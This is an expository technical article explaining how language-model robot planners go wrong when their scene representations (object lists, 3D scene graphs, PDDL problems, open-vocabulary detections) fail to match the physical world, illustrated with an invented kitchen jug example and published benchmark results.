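# Perception-grounding errors between a robot's language plan and the physical scene

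## How a language plan is tied to what a robot sees

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language. A language model turns the request into a sequence of steps, and the robot carries them out with its arm. Every noun in such a plan has to stand for something physical. Grounding means matching a word or symbol in the plan to a particular thing, place or state in the scene around the robot. A grounding error is a mismatch between what the plan refers to and what is there.

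A hypothetical household robot has one arm and a camera. Its owner tells it to "clear the counter and put the glass jug in the cupboard". The cupboard shelf is low, so the arm has to tilt the jug to slide it in. To follow the instruction, the robot needs to find the jug, determine its condition, choose the steps and carry them out.

When a chatbot describes a jug that is not in the photograph, the error has no physical effect until a person acts on it, but in a robot the next component acts on it. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of planners built on language models, gives the example of a robot told to put the knives in the dishwasher when there is no dishwasher. If the plan includes a dishwasher anyway, the robot may put the knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall. Google's developer documentation for *Gemini Robotics ER*, a family of models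 that plan for robots, warns that the models can hallucinate and that physical robots can cause damage, and it makes the developer responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe.

### The parts of the system

Cameras supply colour images. A depth sensor, or a pair of cameras side by side, estimates the distance to the surface shown at each pixel. A perception module, usually several trained models run in sequence, turns the images and distances into a description of objects, their locations and their conditions. The robot stores this description as its world state, often as a scene graph, which records objects and the relations between them.

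The planner, a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), turns the instruction and the world state into steps. A VLM takes images and text and answers in text. The planner chooses the steps from a set of skills, which are short actions the robot can carry out by itself, such as "pick up the jug". Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on robots whose behaviour people can check, notes that a skill may run on a hand-designed controller, a motion planner or a learned policy. A skill may stop because it succeeded, failed or ran out of time, so stopping does not establish that it worked.

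A vision-language-action model (VLA) merges several of these parts. It takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. The term arrived with RT-2, a model that expressed robot actions as text tokens, according to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their survey describes three layouts:

- One network maps images and words to movements.
- A slow VLM passes internal features to a fast action module, and developers train the two together.
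- A high-level model writes out something a person can read, such as a subtask in words or a path across the image, and a separately trained controller follows it.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, requiring a VLA to generate control commands directly. This excludes a model that only picks from a list of ready-made skills. By that definition, the planner in the jug example is not a VLA, although a VLA could carry out its steps. Google DeepMind sells models that divide the work this way. Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* page describes a model that plans multi-step tasks and then hands the movement to a lower-level VLA. Parada (2026) announced the company's newest VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026.

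The system's layout determines how much an engineer can inspect. When a planner directs a separate controller, the engineer can read each written step and often a record of which object it refers to. A single network that does both jobs may produce neither, so the first visible sign of an error may be the arm moving towards the wrong object.

### From pixels to a movement

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with separate perception, planning and execution modules. The jug example can be traced through the same modules.

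The robot takes a pair of images from a stereo camera on its wrist. A depth model compares them and estimates a distance for every pixel, and geometry then turns each pixel into a point in space. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and an image centre at column 320, row 240. A pixel on the jug lies at column 440, row 300, and its depth is 0.90 metres. The corresponding point is

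- (440 − 320) × 0.90 / 600 = 0.18 metres to the right of the camera's axis,
- (300 − 240) × 0.90 / 600 = 0.09 metres below it, and
- 0.90 metres ahead.

The arm's joint angles give the camera's position, so a rotation and a shift can convert the point to the robot's fixed coordinates. Repeating this for every pixel produces a cloud of points that shows the scene's shape but doesn't identify the objects in it.

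The names come from a second branch, which runs in parallel. A VLM receives the image and the instruction and returns a label and a box for each object, along with the goal in symbols. The box around a jug also includes some of the counter and wall, so a segmentation model narrows it to the jug's pixels. The system uses those pixels to select the jug's points from the point cloud, then builds a solid shape from the points and attaches candidate grasps to it.

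The kitchen is now a list. Chakraborty and colleagues write each entry as an object, its current state and the set of states it could be in. For the invented kitchen, part of the list might read:

- (jug_1, empty, {empty, full})
- (cupboard_1, closed, {open, closed})
- (tap_1, off, {on, off})

Relations such as "jug_1 on counter_1" need their own entries, and so does the state of the robot's hand, which is empty. The goal, "jug_1 inside cupboard_1", is also a relation. Every other item on the counter would add another goal.

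The name jug_1 is only a string of characters. A binding records which object in the kitchen the name has been matched to, in this case one cluster of points at one spot on the counter. A description, unlike a binding, may not single out one object. Quartey observes that "the red book" may fit several books and that a relation such as "on the table" can narrow the choice. In a kitchen with two glass jugs, the owner's instruction is ambiguous in the same way, and some part of the system has to choose a jug before the arm moves.

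Next comes the plan. Each step has preconditions, facts that must hold before the step can start. It also adds some facts and deletes others, in a format that goes back to the STRIPS planner of 1971:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

If the arm can reach both the counter and the cupboard from where it stands, three steps are enough for the jug.

| Step | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
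|---|---|---|---|
| open(cupboard_1) | hand empty; cupboard_1 closed | cupboard_1 open | cupboard_1 closed |
| pick(jug_1) | hand empty; jug_1 on counter_1 | holding jug_1 | hand empty; jug_1 on counter_1 |
| place(jug_1, cupboard_1) | holding jug_1; cupboard_1 open | jug_1 inside cupboard_1; hand empty | holding jug_1 |

The stored facts satisfy the first row. Opening the cupboard leaves the hand empty and the jug on the counter, which satisfies the second row. The first two steps together meet the requirements of the third, and the goal holds after the third step.

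To turn this into motion, TiPToP's planner searches for a grasp, a resting place for the object and paths that avoid collisions. A controller then moves the joints along those paths. TiPToP takes images only once, before planning, so the plan doesn't account for anything that changes in the kitchen afterward.

### What a valid plan depends on

A program can check the table by starting from the stored facts, confirming the preconditions of each step, updating the facts and looking for the goal at the end. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) builds the precondition check into the planner. As the language model writes an action, the system blocks any next token that could not continue a permitted action, so every step of a complete plan is permitted at that point in the plan. The authors note that this guarantee carries over to the environment only if the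 model of the actions is sound and the bindings are accurate.

The conditions follow from the check's only inputs, which are the stored facts, the step definitions and the goal. If someone took the jug away, replaced it with a vase or filled it with boiling water, the check would return the same answer as long as the stored facts stayed the same. Quartey makes the point for planning in general that a plan can be correct by construction and still be correct only relative to its specification, grounding and action model.

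Planners of this type usually make this dependence worse by treating any fact missing from the list as false. This is convenient for search, but a fact can be missing because nothing measured it. In Quartey's example, failing to detect a book is not evidence that no book exists. If the robot cannot sense temperature, "jug_1 hot" never enters the list, and the planner treats the jug as cold.

### Four kinds of grounding error

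The plan may mention a hallucinated object, meaning one that the scene does not contain. For example, if the owner broke the jug last week and the counter is bare, the plan might still include pick(jug_1). The planner may have taken the jug from the instruction although it was not on the object list, or the perception module may have put it on the list by mistake. Chakraborty and colleagues count a hallucination when the model's output mentions an object or state that the scene description does not support. That test catches a jug that the planner added but misses one that the perception module added, because the description then supports it.

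The binding can also match a name in the plan to the wrong object. Suppose a clear glass vase stands on the counter, the jug is behind the toaster, and the binding matches jug_1 to the vase. This error is hard to detect because every step can still succeed. The arm lifts the vase, tilts it and slides it into the cupboard, and the goal is then met according to the stored facts. A check that the gripper holds something would also pass.

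In the next case the robot has the right jug in the right place, but the jug is full of hot water and the arm cannot safely tilt it. The error concerns an affordance, which is an action that an object allows a given robot to perform in a given state. (Some systems compute an affordance score, which estimates the probability that a skill will succeed if it starts now.) The perception module may have misread the state and stored "empty". But the place step in the table has no precondition about contents, so even a correct entry of "full" would not have blocked it. Quartey gives a milder example of the same gap, in which a record of whether a book is on a table may be enough for one planner but omit information about access to the book that a particular grasping skill requires. A missing precondition is partly a fault in the action model, but I still count it as a grounding error because the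 plan assumes an action that the real jug does not allow.

The last kind is a stale world state, a stored description that was once right but no longer matches the scene. For example, the owner moved the jug to the dining table an hour ago, but the robot's list still has it on the counter. The jug exists and the name refers to the right object, but the listed location is out of date. Looking around the house again could therefore repair the plan, whereas it would not find the jug that broke. A robot can also cause this error itself by moving an object without updating its entry.

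These kinds of error can overlap. If the owner filled the jug after the robot last looked at it, the robot's record of the jug as empty is out of date, which also makes tilting the jug unsafe.

### Planning errors and control errors

In a planning error, the steps are wrong even though the facts and bindings are right. If the first two rows of the table were swapped, the robot would pick up the jug and then have no free hand for the cupboard door. The precondition check finds this mistake from the stored facts alone, without using the cameras.

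In a control error, the target is right but the movement fails, as when the fingers close on the jug and the wet glass slips out. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction between grounding and control errors into a monitor that runs alongside a VLA. The monitor tests the binding first. In a target failure, the robot is heading for the wrong object, so the system runs object detection again and changes the binding. In an execution failure, the robot has the right object but the grasp comes up empty, the lift fails or the release is unstable, so the system keeps the target and a simple local controller takes over the hand. Testing in that order seems right, since a better grasp doesn't help if the robot is reaching for the vase instead of the jug.

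The causes can be hard to tell apart by watching the robot. If the gripper closes on air above the counter, the jug may be a hallucination, it may have moved an hour earlier, or it may be there but the fingers missed it by two centimetres. To tell which happened, an engineer needs the stored facts and bindings from the moment of the attempt and independent evidence of where the jug was.

Published papers also categorize these failures differently. *UniPlan* (2026) describes a planner that uses PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for facts and steps. It uses "grounding error" for cases where the VLM identifies the right object but misreads its state. It counts a missed object as a perception error and puts misunderstood instructions in a separate category. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) classes choosing the wrong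 receptacle as a task grounding failure. It does the same for placing objects in the wrong order, which would be a planning error if the facts were right. It lists grasping a neighbouring object as an execution failure, along with slips and drops. A robot holding the vase may therefore have had the correct binding but closed its fingers in the wrong place.

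## Building the map or scene graph the planner reads

The object list in the jug example came from a single pair of images. A robot that works throughout a home has to combine thousands of images into one map, and grounding errors can enter at every stage, before anyone gives the robot an instruction.

The map often takes the form of a three-dimensional scene graph. Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), in *3D Scene Graphs*, a survey of the field, define one as a tuple:

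G = (V, V_g, V_f, E, E_f, [L])

V is the set of nodes, such as objects and rooms. V_g assigns each node the 3D map points it occupies, which ties the name jug_1 to a spot in the kitchen. V_f gives nodes their attributes, such as a label, a colour or a state. E is the set of edges between nodes, and E_f gives each edge its meaning, such as "on", "inside" or "controls". The optional L sorts the nodes into layers, such as rooms and the objects within them.

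### From images to nodes and edges

Most systems outline objects in flat images and then lift the outlines into 3D. Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptGraphs*, describe one such system in enough detail to follow:

1. A segmentation model outlines every region that looks like a separate thing, without naming it. A second model turns each region into a feature vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for things that look alike.
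2. The region's pixels become points in space, as in the jug example, and a clustering step discards stray points.
3. The system compares the new points with the objects already on the map, then either merges them into one of those objects or starts a new one.
4. After the last image, a VLM describes each object from its ten best views, and a language model condenses the ten descriptions into one caption.
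5. The system measures how far the objects' boxes overlap and keeps a small set of pairs that link the objects together. For each pair, a language model receives the two captions and locations and proposes a relation, such as "a on b".
6. A program writes out each object's caption and box as structured text.

The merging step determines how many jugs end up on the map. The system adds two scores. The geometric score is the share of the new points that lie within 2.5 centimetres of the stored object's points. The visual score is (c + 1) / 2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors. If the best total exceeds 1.1, the new detection joins that object. Three detections with invented numbers show how this can go right or wrong:

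| New detection, compared with jug_1 | Geometric | Visual | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jug, from slightly further left | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 | Joins jug_1 |
| The jug, from the opposite side | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Becomes jug_2 |
| A glass vase touching the jug | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.25 | Joins jug_1 |

In the second row, the map gains a duplicate jug. The back of the jug is more than 2.5 centimetres from its front, so the two sets of points barely overlap unless the robot also took views from in between. In the third row, the vase is merged into the jug, leaving one oddly shaped object in the map. Moving the threshold to reduce one of these errors increases the other.

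When the system matches a detection to an object already in the map, it averages the new feature vector into the stored one. One bad view among ten has little effect on the average, but averaging doesn't remove a fault that all ten views share. Clear glass can cause such a fault because depth sensors often get no usable reading from it.

Relations between objects can also be wrong or missing. The language model in step 5 receives captions and coordinates, not the image, so a wrong caption can lead to a wrong relation. The linking step also keeps at most n − 1 pairs for n objects. With five objects, it keeps at most four of the ten possible pairs, so the graph may omit "jug behind toaster".

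Other systems use a geometric rule. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), "a on b" holds if the centre of a is above b's supporting surface and within a set distance of it. If that distance is 10 centimetres and the jug is 26 centimetres tall (again, invented numbers), the centre of a jug standing on the counter is 13 centimetres above the surface. The rule then misses the relation even though every measurement is right.

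### How accurate the result is

Gu and colleagues asked human raters to judge the graphs of seven rooms. On average, the raters accepted 71% of the captions and 88% of the relations. Each graph had 23 to 60 recognisable objects and up to five duplicates. The captioning model caused most of the label errors. It dates from 2023, so a current VLM would probably do better.

Both percentages cover only what the graph contained, not the objects the system missed or the relations it never proposed. These omissions may matter more for an instruction like "clear the counter". If a bowl has no node, the robot will leave it on the counter, and the graph will still show the goal as met.

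Rotondi and colleagues trace many of these faults to the chain of separate models. An early mistake leads to duplicated, fragmented or missing nodes, which then produce wrong edges. They also point out that real objects don't always have clear boundaries. A row of six fitted cupboards could reasonably be one node or six, but to open a door the robot needs a node for that individual cupboard.

Attributes raise a different problem, because nobody knows when the map is built which ones a later task will need. The survey suggests storing a compact visual record and extracting details on demand. If someone asked the robot to tilt the jug, it would then check whether the jug holds water.

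### The jug scene as a graph and as text

In the invented kitchen, a correct graph might look like this:

```
kitchen_1
├── counter_1
│   ├── jug_1       on counter_1    glass, empty
│   ├── vase_1      on counter_1    glass
│   └── toaster_1   on counter_1    off
└── cupboard_1                      closed
```

A language model receives the graph as text. In a format close to the one that Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2023), in *SayPlan*, use, the entry for the jug could read (the coordinates are invented):

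```
{name: jug_1, type: object, location: counter_1,
 affordances: [pick, pour], state: empty,
 attributes: [glass, clear], position: [1.42, 0.35, 0.98]}
```

This one entry replaces several thousand points and every image of the jug. If the object is really the vase, nothing in the text would reveal it. The entry also records "empty" without a confidence level or a time of observation. Some graphs do keep times. *Event-Grounding Graph* (Nguyen, Verdoja and Kyrki, 2025), for example, attaches a time interval to each relation. Graphs that keep confidence levels are rarer. Rotondi and colleagues find that most systems keep a single estimate of the world, and *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) lists carrying uncertainty from perception through to the finished map as an open problem.

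### Reading only part of a large graph

A whole building produces far more text than one kitchen, and most of it has nothing to do with the jug. SayPlan was an early method for limiting how much of that text the planner reads. Its graph has four levels: floors, rooms, fixed items and movable objects. A program first collapses the graph to its top level. The language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, then issues commands to expand a node, which reveals its contents, or to contract one that turned out to be irrelevant. For the jug, it might expand the ground floor and then the kitchen, and leave the bedrooms collapsed.

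Collapsing the graph cut its initial description from 6,731 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) to 878 for an office, and from 6,598 to 1,817 for a house. GPT-4 found a suitable part of the graph in 86.7% of simple searches and 73.3% of complex ones. It failed on requests that required counting, comparing distances or handling a negation, such as finding an office without a cabinet. These results are three years old, so they are a poor guide to current models.

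SayPlan's other limitation is that its search follows the graph's edges, and a better language model would not change this. If the graph places the jug in the dining room, expanding the kitchen will never reveal it, even if the jug is really there. Rana and colleagues assume that the graph is finished in advance and that objects stay where they were when it was built.

Later systems let the model query the graph as a database. Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, compared this with pasting the graph into the prompt. They used two graphs built from a walking robot's cameras, one of an office floor with 65 objects and one of an outdoor camp with 314 objects and almost 16,000 places. GPT-4.1 had to answer questions about the scene and translate instructions into formal goals.

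| Task and graph | Whole graph in the prompt | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, small graph | 75% | 85% |
| Questions, large graph | 33% | 77% |
| Instructions, small graph | 65% | 65% |
| Instructions, large graph | 41% | 56% |

On the large graph, the average input per instruction was 582,202 tokens with the whole graph in the prompt, and 2,395 tokens plus about 1,600 tokens of query results with queries. For a single kitchen, putting the whole graph in the prompt may be good enough. The researchers scored the answers against the graph itself, so the table measures how well a model reads a map, not whether the map was right.

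Querying the map also makes correct labels more important. If the map labels a jug as a vase, a search for jugs will miss it, and the robot has no reason to look at the object again. In a robot demonstration by Ray and colleagues, the map mislabeled a bag as a bicycle. The user noticed the error by asking the robot what it had seen, corrected the label in ordinary language, and then had the robot fetch the bag.

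Several other designs narrow the graph. The planner in *SG-CoT* (2026) calls functions that fetch nodes by attribute, such as all red objects. *GraphThink* (2026) keeps only objects relevant to the task, typically fewer than 20 in its household benchmark. *OntoPlan* (2026) ties the scene representation to an ontology, a formal scheme of categories.

### From the graph to a formal planning problem

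A classical planner cannot read the graph until a program or a language model has rewritten it in a notation such as PDDL. Musumeci, Brienza and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters! Relaxing Goals with LLMs for Feasible 3D Scene Planning*, describe the conversion. The nodes become typed objects. Relations and attributes, together with some background knowledge, become predicates, and the facts that currently hold become the initial state. The actions come from a separate library. For the jug, the result would include:

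```
(:objects jug_1 - item  counter_1 - surface  cupboard_1 - container)
(:init (on jug_1 counter_1) (closed cupboard_1) (hand-empty))
(:goal (inside jug_1 cupboard_1))
```

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning*, skip the notation and plan directly on the graph. Their planner compares the current graph with the goal graph and turns each difference into an action. Deleting the edge between jug and counter means picking the jug up, inserting an edge between jug and cupboard means placing it there, and changing "closed" to "open" means opening the door. A wrong edge therefore leads directly to a wrong movement. The graph may also contain guesses, because a language model proposes likely places for objects the robot hasn't found yet. The system revises a guess if the robot arrives and the object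 isn't there.

Classical planners and language models respond differently when the scene makes a request impossible. Musumeci and colleagues give the example of a request for two forks when the drawer is blocked and no clean forks are available. A language model tends to propose opening the drawer and taking the forks anyway, while a classical planner with correct facts returns no plan. But a classical planner also relies on its facts when they are wrong. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) reports that a language model wrote problem files in which a carton was "inside" a floor. Other files lacked an "inside" fact, so the planner treated objects in closed containers as within reach.

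Agia, Jatavallabhula and colleagues found in *TASKOGRAPHY* that even small environments produce scene graphs with hundreds of objects and symbols, which makes formal planning on the full graph impractical. The graph must be pruned first, and pruning can remove a fact that the task needs.

| What the planner receives | What it loses | Errors that enter |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Everything out of view, and lasting names for individual objects | The VLM mentions an absent object, or means a different jug from one image to the next |
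| Flat object list | Relations, unless it also has positions to work them out from | Duplicates, missing objects, wrong labels |
| Scene graph as text | Appearance, detailed shape and usually confidence | The same as for the list, plus missing or wrong edges and missing attributes |
| Formal planning problem | Anything that has no predicate | The same as for the graph, plus translation mistakes, any of which can leave no plan or an invalid one |

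In lower rows of the table, a program can check more of the plan, but the planner is less likely to detect the perception module's errors. A VLM given the image could still detect that the "jug" has no handle. For a robot that handles glass, it therefore seems worth keeping the image available even when the plan comes from a graph.

### Plans that run and still fail

*SCOPE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested several planners on the same 100 faulty graphs, with 300 instructions. A language model had written the graphs, which contained logical errors and lacked attributes, such as the fact that a container can open. Software checked whether the actions could execute, and a language model then graded each result from 0 to 4. Only a 4 counted as success.

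| Planner | Executable | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-As-Planner (a language model writes the plan in one pass) | 29.67% | 27.00% |
| LLM+P (a language model writes a formal problem for a classical planner) | 48.00% | 41.67% |
| LLMGenPlan (a language model writes a program that produces plans) | 36.67% | 6.33% |
| LLMGenPlan with retries | 61.33% | 23.00% |
| DELTA (a classical planner solves a series of smaller goals) | 67.00% | 46.33% |
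| SCOPE (like DELTA, but repairs the graph when planning fails) | 92.67% | 70.67% |

The paper defines executability as the share of actions that execute. However, every score for a group of 100 tasks is a whole percentage, which suggests that the researchers counted whole plans instead. If so, LLMGenPlan with retries produced 184 plans that ran and 69 that carried out the instruction, so at least 115 ran without carrying it out.

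The retries explain much of the gap. After a failed check, the language model tries again until the actions are valid, but the check compares the actions only with the graph, not with the instruction. A plan that puts the toaster in the cupboard passes if the toaster fits the preconditions, and so does a plan that stores the jug but leaves everything else on the counter. SayPlan's results show a similar pattern. On long tasks, its feedback loop raised the share of executable plans from 13.3%, for the better of two comparison planners, to 86.6%, while the share of correct plans rose only from 66.7% to 73.3%.

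LLM+P has a much smaller gap because its classical planner usually returned no plan when a fact was missing. This is often the better way for a physical robot to fail, because the arm stays still.

SCOPE's high score needs careful interpretation because, when the planner gets stuck, the system works out which fact would let the action proceed and adds it to the graph. This is reasonable for generating training data, SCOPE's purpose, because the graph defines what is true in an invented scene. In a real kitchen, if the system added "can open" to a cupboard that someone had painted shut, the planner would proceed but the arm would fail to open the cupboard.

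A correct graph does not prevent every grounding error. Li, Gao and colleagues trained a small language model on SCOPE's data and tested it on correct graphs taken directly from a simulator. It failed on 111 of 300 tasks, and in 21 of those it made errors such as trying to interact with objects that did not exist.

### Random noise and real cameras

Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, tested a planner called GiG (Graph-in-Graph) against objects that appear or vanish at random. GiG keeps a scene graph and updates it with each observation. A second graph records the sequence of states and actions so that the system can detect loops. The test used Robotouille, a simulated kitchen with ten recipes and ten starting layouts for each. At set intervals, the researchers added items to the text observation or removed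 them. They compared GiG with ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action and keeps a running history, and ReCAP, which organises its goals as a tree.

| Planner | No noise | Noise every 10 steps | Noise every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiG | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| ReAct | 74% | 67% | 62% |
| ReCAP | 71% | 66% | 62% |

The researchers attribute the difference to GiG's graph, where a later observation corrects a false entry, whereas a running history keeps the false observation next to the true ones. That is plausible, but the 93% version of GiG also used a lookahead module, which computed the outcome of each available action from the simulator's own rules. If the noise did not affect that module, the module may have helped GiG ignore false items, and the test does not separate its effect from the graph's. The exact size of ReAct's fall is also uncertain because each figure comes from only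 100 attempts.

Camera errors are often correlated from one look to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector misses a jug in 10% of looks. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 1 in 100,000, and repeated updates will soon correct the graph. But if the detector misses the jug because the jug is clear glass against a white wall, the fifth look will fail for the same reason as the first, and updating will leave the error in the graph.

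The test also skipped the steps that introduce errors into a map built from camera images. A fixed program turned exact text into the graph, so no object's position was off by 5 centimetres, no vase was merged with a jug, and no label was wrong in every view. GraphThink relies on any remaining errors later causing failed actions or contradictory observations. A vase mislabelled as a jug may cause neither, because the arm can still lift it and every later observation repeats the label. A harder test would give one object the same wrong label for a whole task. In that test, a persistent graph might have no advantage over a running history.

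## Checking that the objects in a plan exist and are the right ones

A planner given an accurate object list can still write a plan that relies on an object not on the list. HEAL (Chakraborty et al., June 2025) measured how often 12 language models do this. Each model received a household instruction and a list of the objects in a simulated scene, and had to write the goal in a formal notation, naming the objects and their intended final states or relations. Later modules build the steps from that goal, so an absent object named in the goal can end up in the plan.

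The scenes came from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The researchers made the instruction and the scene disagree in four ways, for a total of 2,574 prompts. Applied to the jug, the changes would look like this:

| Change | Jug example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | The instruction also mentions a blender, and the kitchen has none | 438 |
| Missing object | The jug disappears from the object list | 1,260 |
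| Synonym | The list calls the jug a "pitcher" | 438 |
| Contradiction | The list describes another room, with no jug, counter or cupboard | 438 |

The researchers scored the answers with CHAIR and POPE, two measures that originated in research on image captions:

- CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned
- POPE = absent objects mentioned / absent objects asked about

Suppose the kitchen has no dishwasher and no blender, and the model's goal mentions the jug, the cupboard, the counter and the dishwasher. One of the four objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR is 25%. If the goal mentioned six more real objects, CHAIR would fall to 10%, although the robot would still go looking for a dishwasher. POPE avoids this dilution by checking whether the goal mentions each object on a list of absent ones. If the list contains the dishwasher and the blender, POPE is 50%, however many real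 objects the goal mentions.

These are the CHAIR results for five of the models in VirtualHome:

| Model | Unchanged prompt | Distractor | Missing object | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
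| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but its POPE score on the contradiction prompts was still 20%, compared with 60% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models generally did better in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions specify where each object goes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on BEHAVIOR's contradiction prompts, while Llama-3.3-70B had a CHAIR score of 45%.

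Many of these errors seem to arise because certain objects usually go together. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry scene, the models tended to include the machine anyway but leave out the soap. Two small reasoning models also output their reasoning, and one output included the argument that the machine was implied because the task involved loading clothes into it.

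An answer can also mention only objects that exist and still be wrong. In one prompt, the instruction was to turn on the washing machine, but the scene contained only a bathroom and a shower. The model set the goal of turning on the shower. CHAIR and POPE both give this answer a perfect score because the shower exists. A robot that carried it out in a real bathroom would run water over anything in the shower.

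### Does HEAL overstate the problem?

The synonym results are questionable because HEAL counts "bucket" as a hallucination when the list has a "pail", though the model has only used another name for a listed object. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a planner needs consistent names, which is true, since a program searching the list for "bucket" will find nothing. But a translation table can fix a mismatched name, whereas the robot should not proceed if the object is absent. It seems better to report mismatched names and absent objects separately, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose synonym score is more than twice its contradiction score.

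Some distractor results raise a similar doubt. In one example, the robot is told not to bump into a printer that isn't there, and the model adds the goal of not touching the printer. This counts as a hallucination, but a robot could satisfy the goal without doing anything. Neither objection much affects the contradiction prompts, which produced the highest scores for most models.

The researchers also tried to get three smaller models to correct themselves. They told the model either that its answer was inconsistent with the scene (general feedback) or which objects were absent (specific feedback). With distractors, specific feedback cut Llama-3-8B's POPE score from 61% to zero. It worked less well on contradictions, where CHAIR fell from 38.5% to 17.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.6% to 38.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Specific feedback also requires a program that can already identify the absent objects,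 and that program could simply block the plan.

The researchers gave three small VLMs the distractor prompts with the scene as an image, as text or as both. Adding the image to the text helped somewhat, lowering Gemma-3-12B's POPE score from 33% to 24%. Its score with the image alone was 37%, and the three formats ranked in the same order for the other two models. However, the test covered only one of the four changes.

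All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the percentages are a weak guide to current planners. Even within the study, newer models did not always do better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on contradictions, and switching off 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode cut its CHAIR score from 36.0% to 18.4%.

The more recent measurements concern related tasks. In November 2026, Paul, Butani and Martinson tested one of these, searching a robot's stored images, in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*. They gave a language model captions of the five most promising images and told it to choose one or report that the object was absent. It correctly reported only about 9% of absent objects as absent. If the captions mentioned a sink and a bottle of cleaner, for example, the model might infer that dish soap was there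 too. The model was Gemma 3, from March 2025, so this result doesn't show how the best 2026 models would do either.

### Why a detector tends to find a jug

Even if the planner names only real objects, the robot still has to find them in an image. Many robots use an open-vocabulary detector, which accepts any name as a query. If the named object isn't in the image, the detector tends to return the closest match instead.

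In the simplest case, similarity search, the system turns the word "jug" and each stored image into feature vectors, then picks the image with the highest cosine similarity. Some image always has the highest similarity, so the search returns a result even in a house without a jug. A minimum score helps only if real jugs reliably score higher than everything else, but a clear glass vase may well score higher than a jug half hidden behind a toaster.

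A detector typically scores each candidate region of the image against the names in the query, gives the region its best-scoring name and keeps it if the score exceeds a threshold. If the query contains only "jug", the detector can only label a vase "jug" or discard it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Cost of Omission* that in detectors that mix text into their visual features, the names in the query also change how the network represents the image. When they queried one such detector, Grounding DINO-L, for eight kinds of object, including bowls, it labelled a vase as a bowl. Across 5,000 photographs, boxes labelled with queried names covered about 52% of the objects whose own names were missing from the query.

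The researchers then added names of other things in the scene, guessed by a separate image model. The detector could use these names while processing the image but could not report them. Mislabelled objects fell from 52 to about 11 per 100, and from 58 to 25 for a second detector, LLMDet-L. In a related test on Grounding DINO-L, adding names of objects that were present raised a standard accuracy score by 12.4 points, while adding the same number of names of absent objects raised it by only 0.65.

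This doesn't apply to detectors that compute their visual features without the text, which changed little when names were missing. Adding a name closely related to the queried one can also lower the score of a real instance, so the method removes synonyms and directly related categories before adding names.

False alarm rates vary enormously between detectors and settings:

- *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on 4,400 forest images without people. At a score threshold of 0.25, a detector called GLIP reported about 21 people per image.
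- *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) asked a detector called OWL-ViT for classes that were absent from 100 everyday photographs. It returned at least one box in 649 of 17,947 queries, or 3.6%, at a threshold of 0.10.

The second figure is probably too optimistic for the jug, because the queries covered absent classes in general. Most of those classes presumably looked like nothing in the photograph, whereas the vase looks a lot like a jug. The choice of word also mattered for about 6% of the image and class pairs in the comparison, where one wording produced a detection and another did not.

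Some newer models separate the question of whether an object is present from the question of where it is. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a segmentation model that first estimates the probability that the named thing appears anywhere in the image. It then scores each region on the assumption that the thing is present, and multiplies the two numbers:

final score = P(present) × P(this region matches, given present)

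If the vase scores 0.90 as the best match for "jug" but the probability of a jug being present is 0.20 (both numbers invented), the final score is their product, 0.18, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject the vase. The developers also trained the model on difficult examples in which the named object was absent. But both estimates come from the same image, so a vase that looks enough like a jug can raise both.

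### What a detection is worth

How far to trust a reported jug depends on how likely the jug was to be there in the first place. Suppose a detector reports the jug 90% of the time when it is there and 5% of the time when it is not (these numbers are invented). Call these rates d and f, and let p be the share of searches in which the jug is really there. Then:

P(jug is there | detector reports it) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

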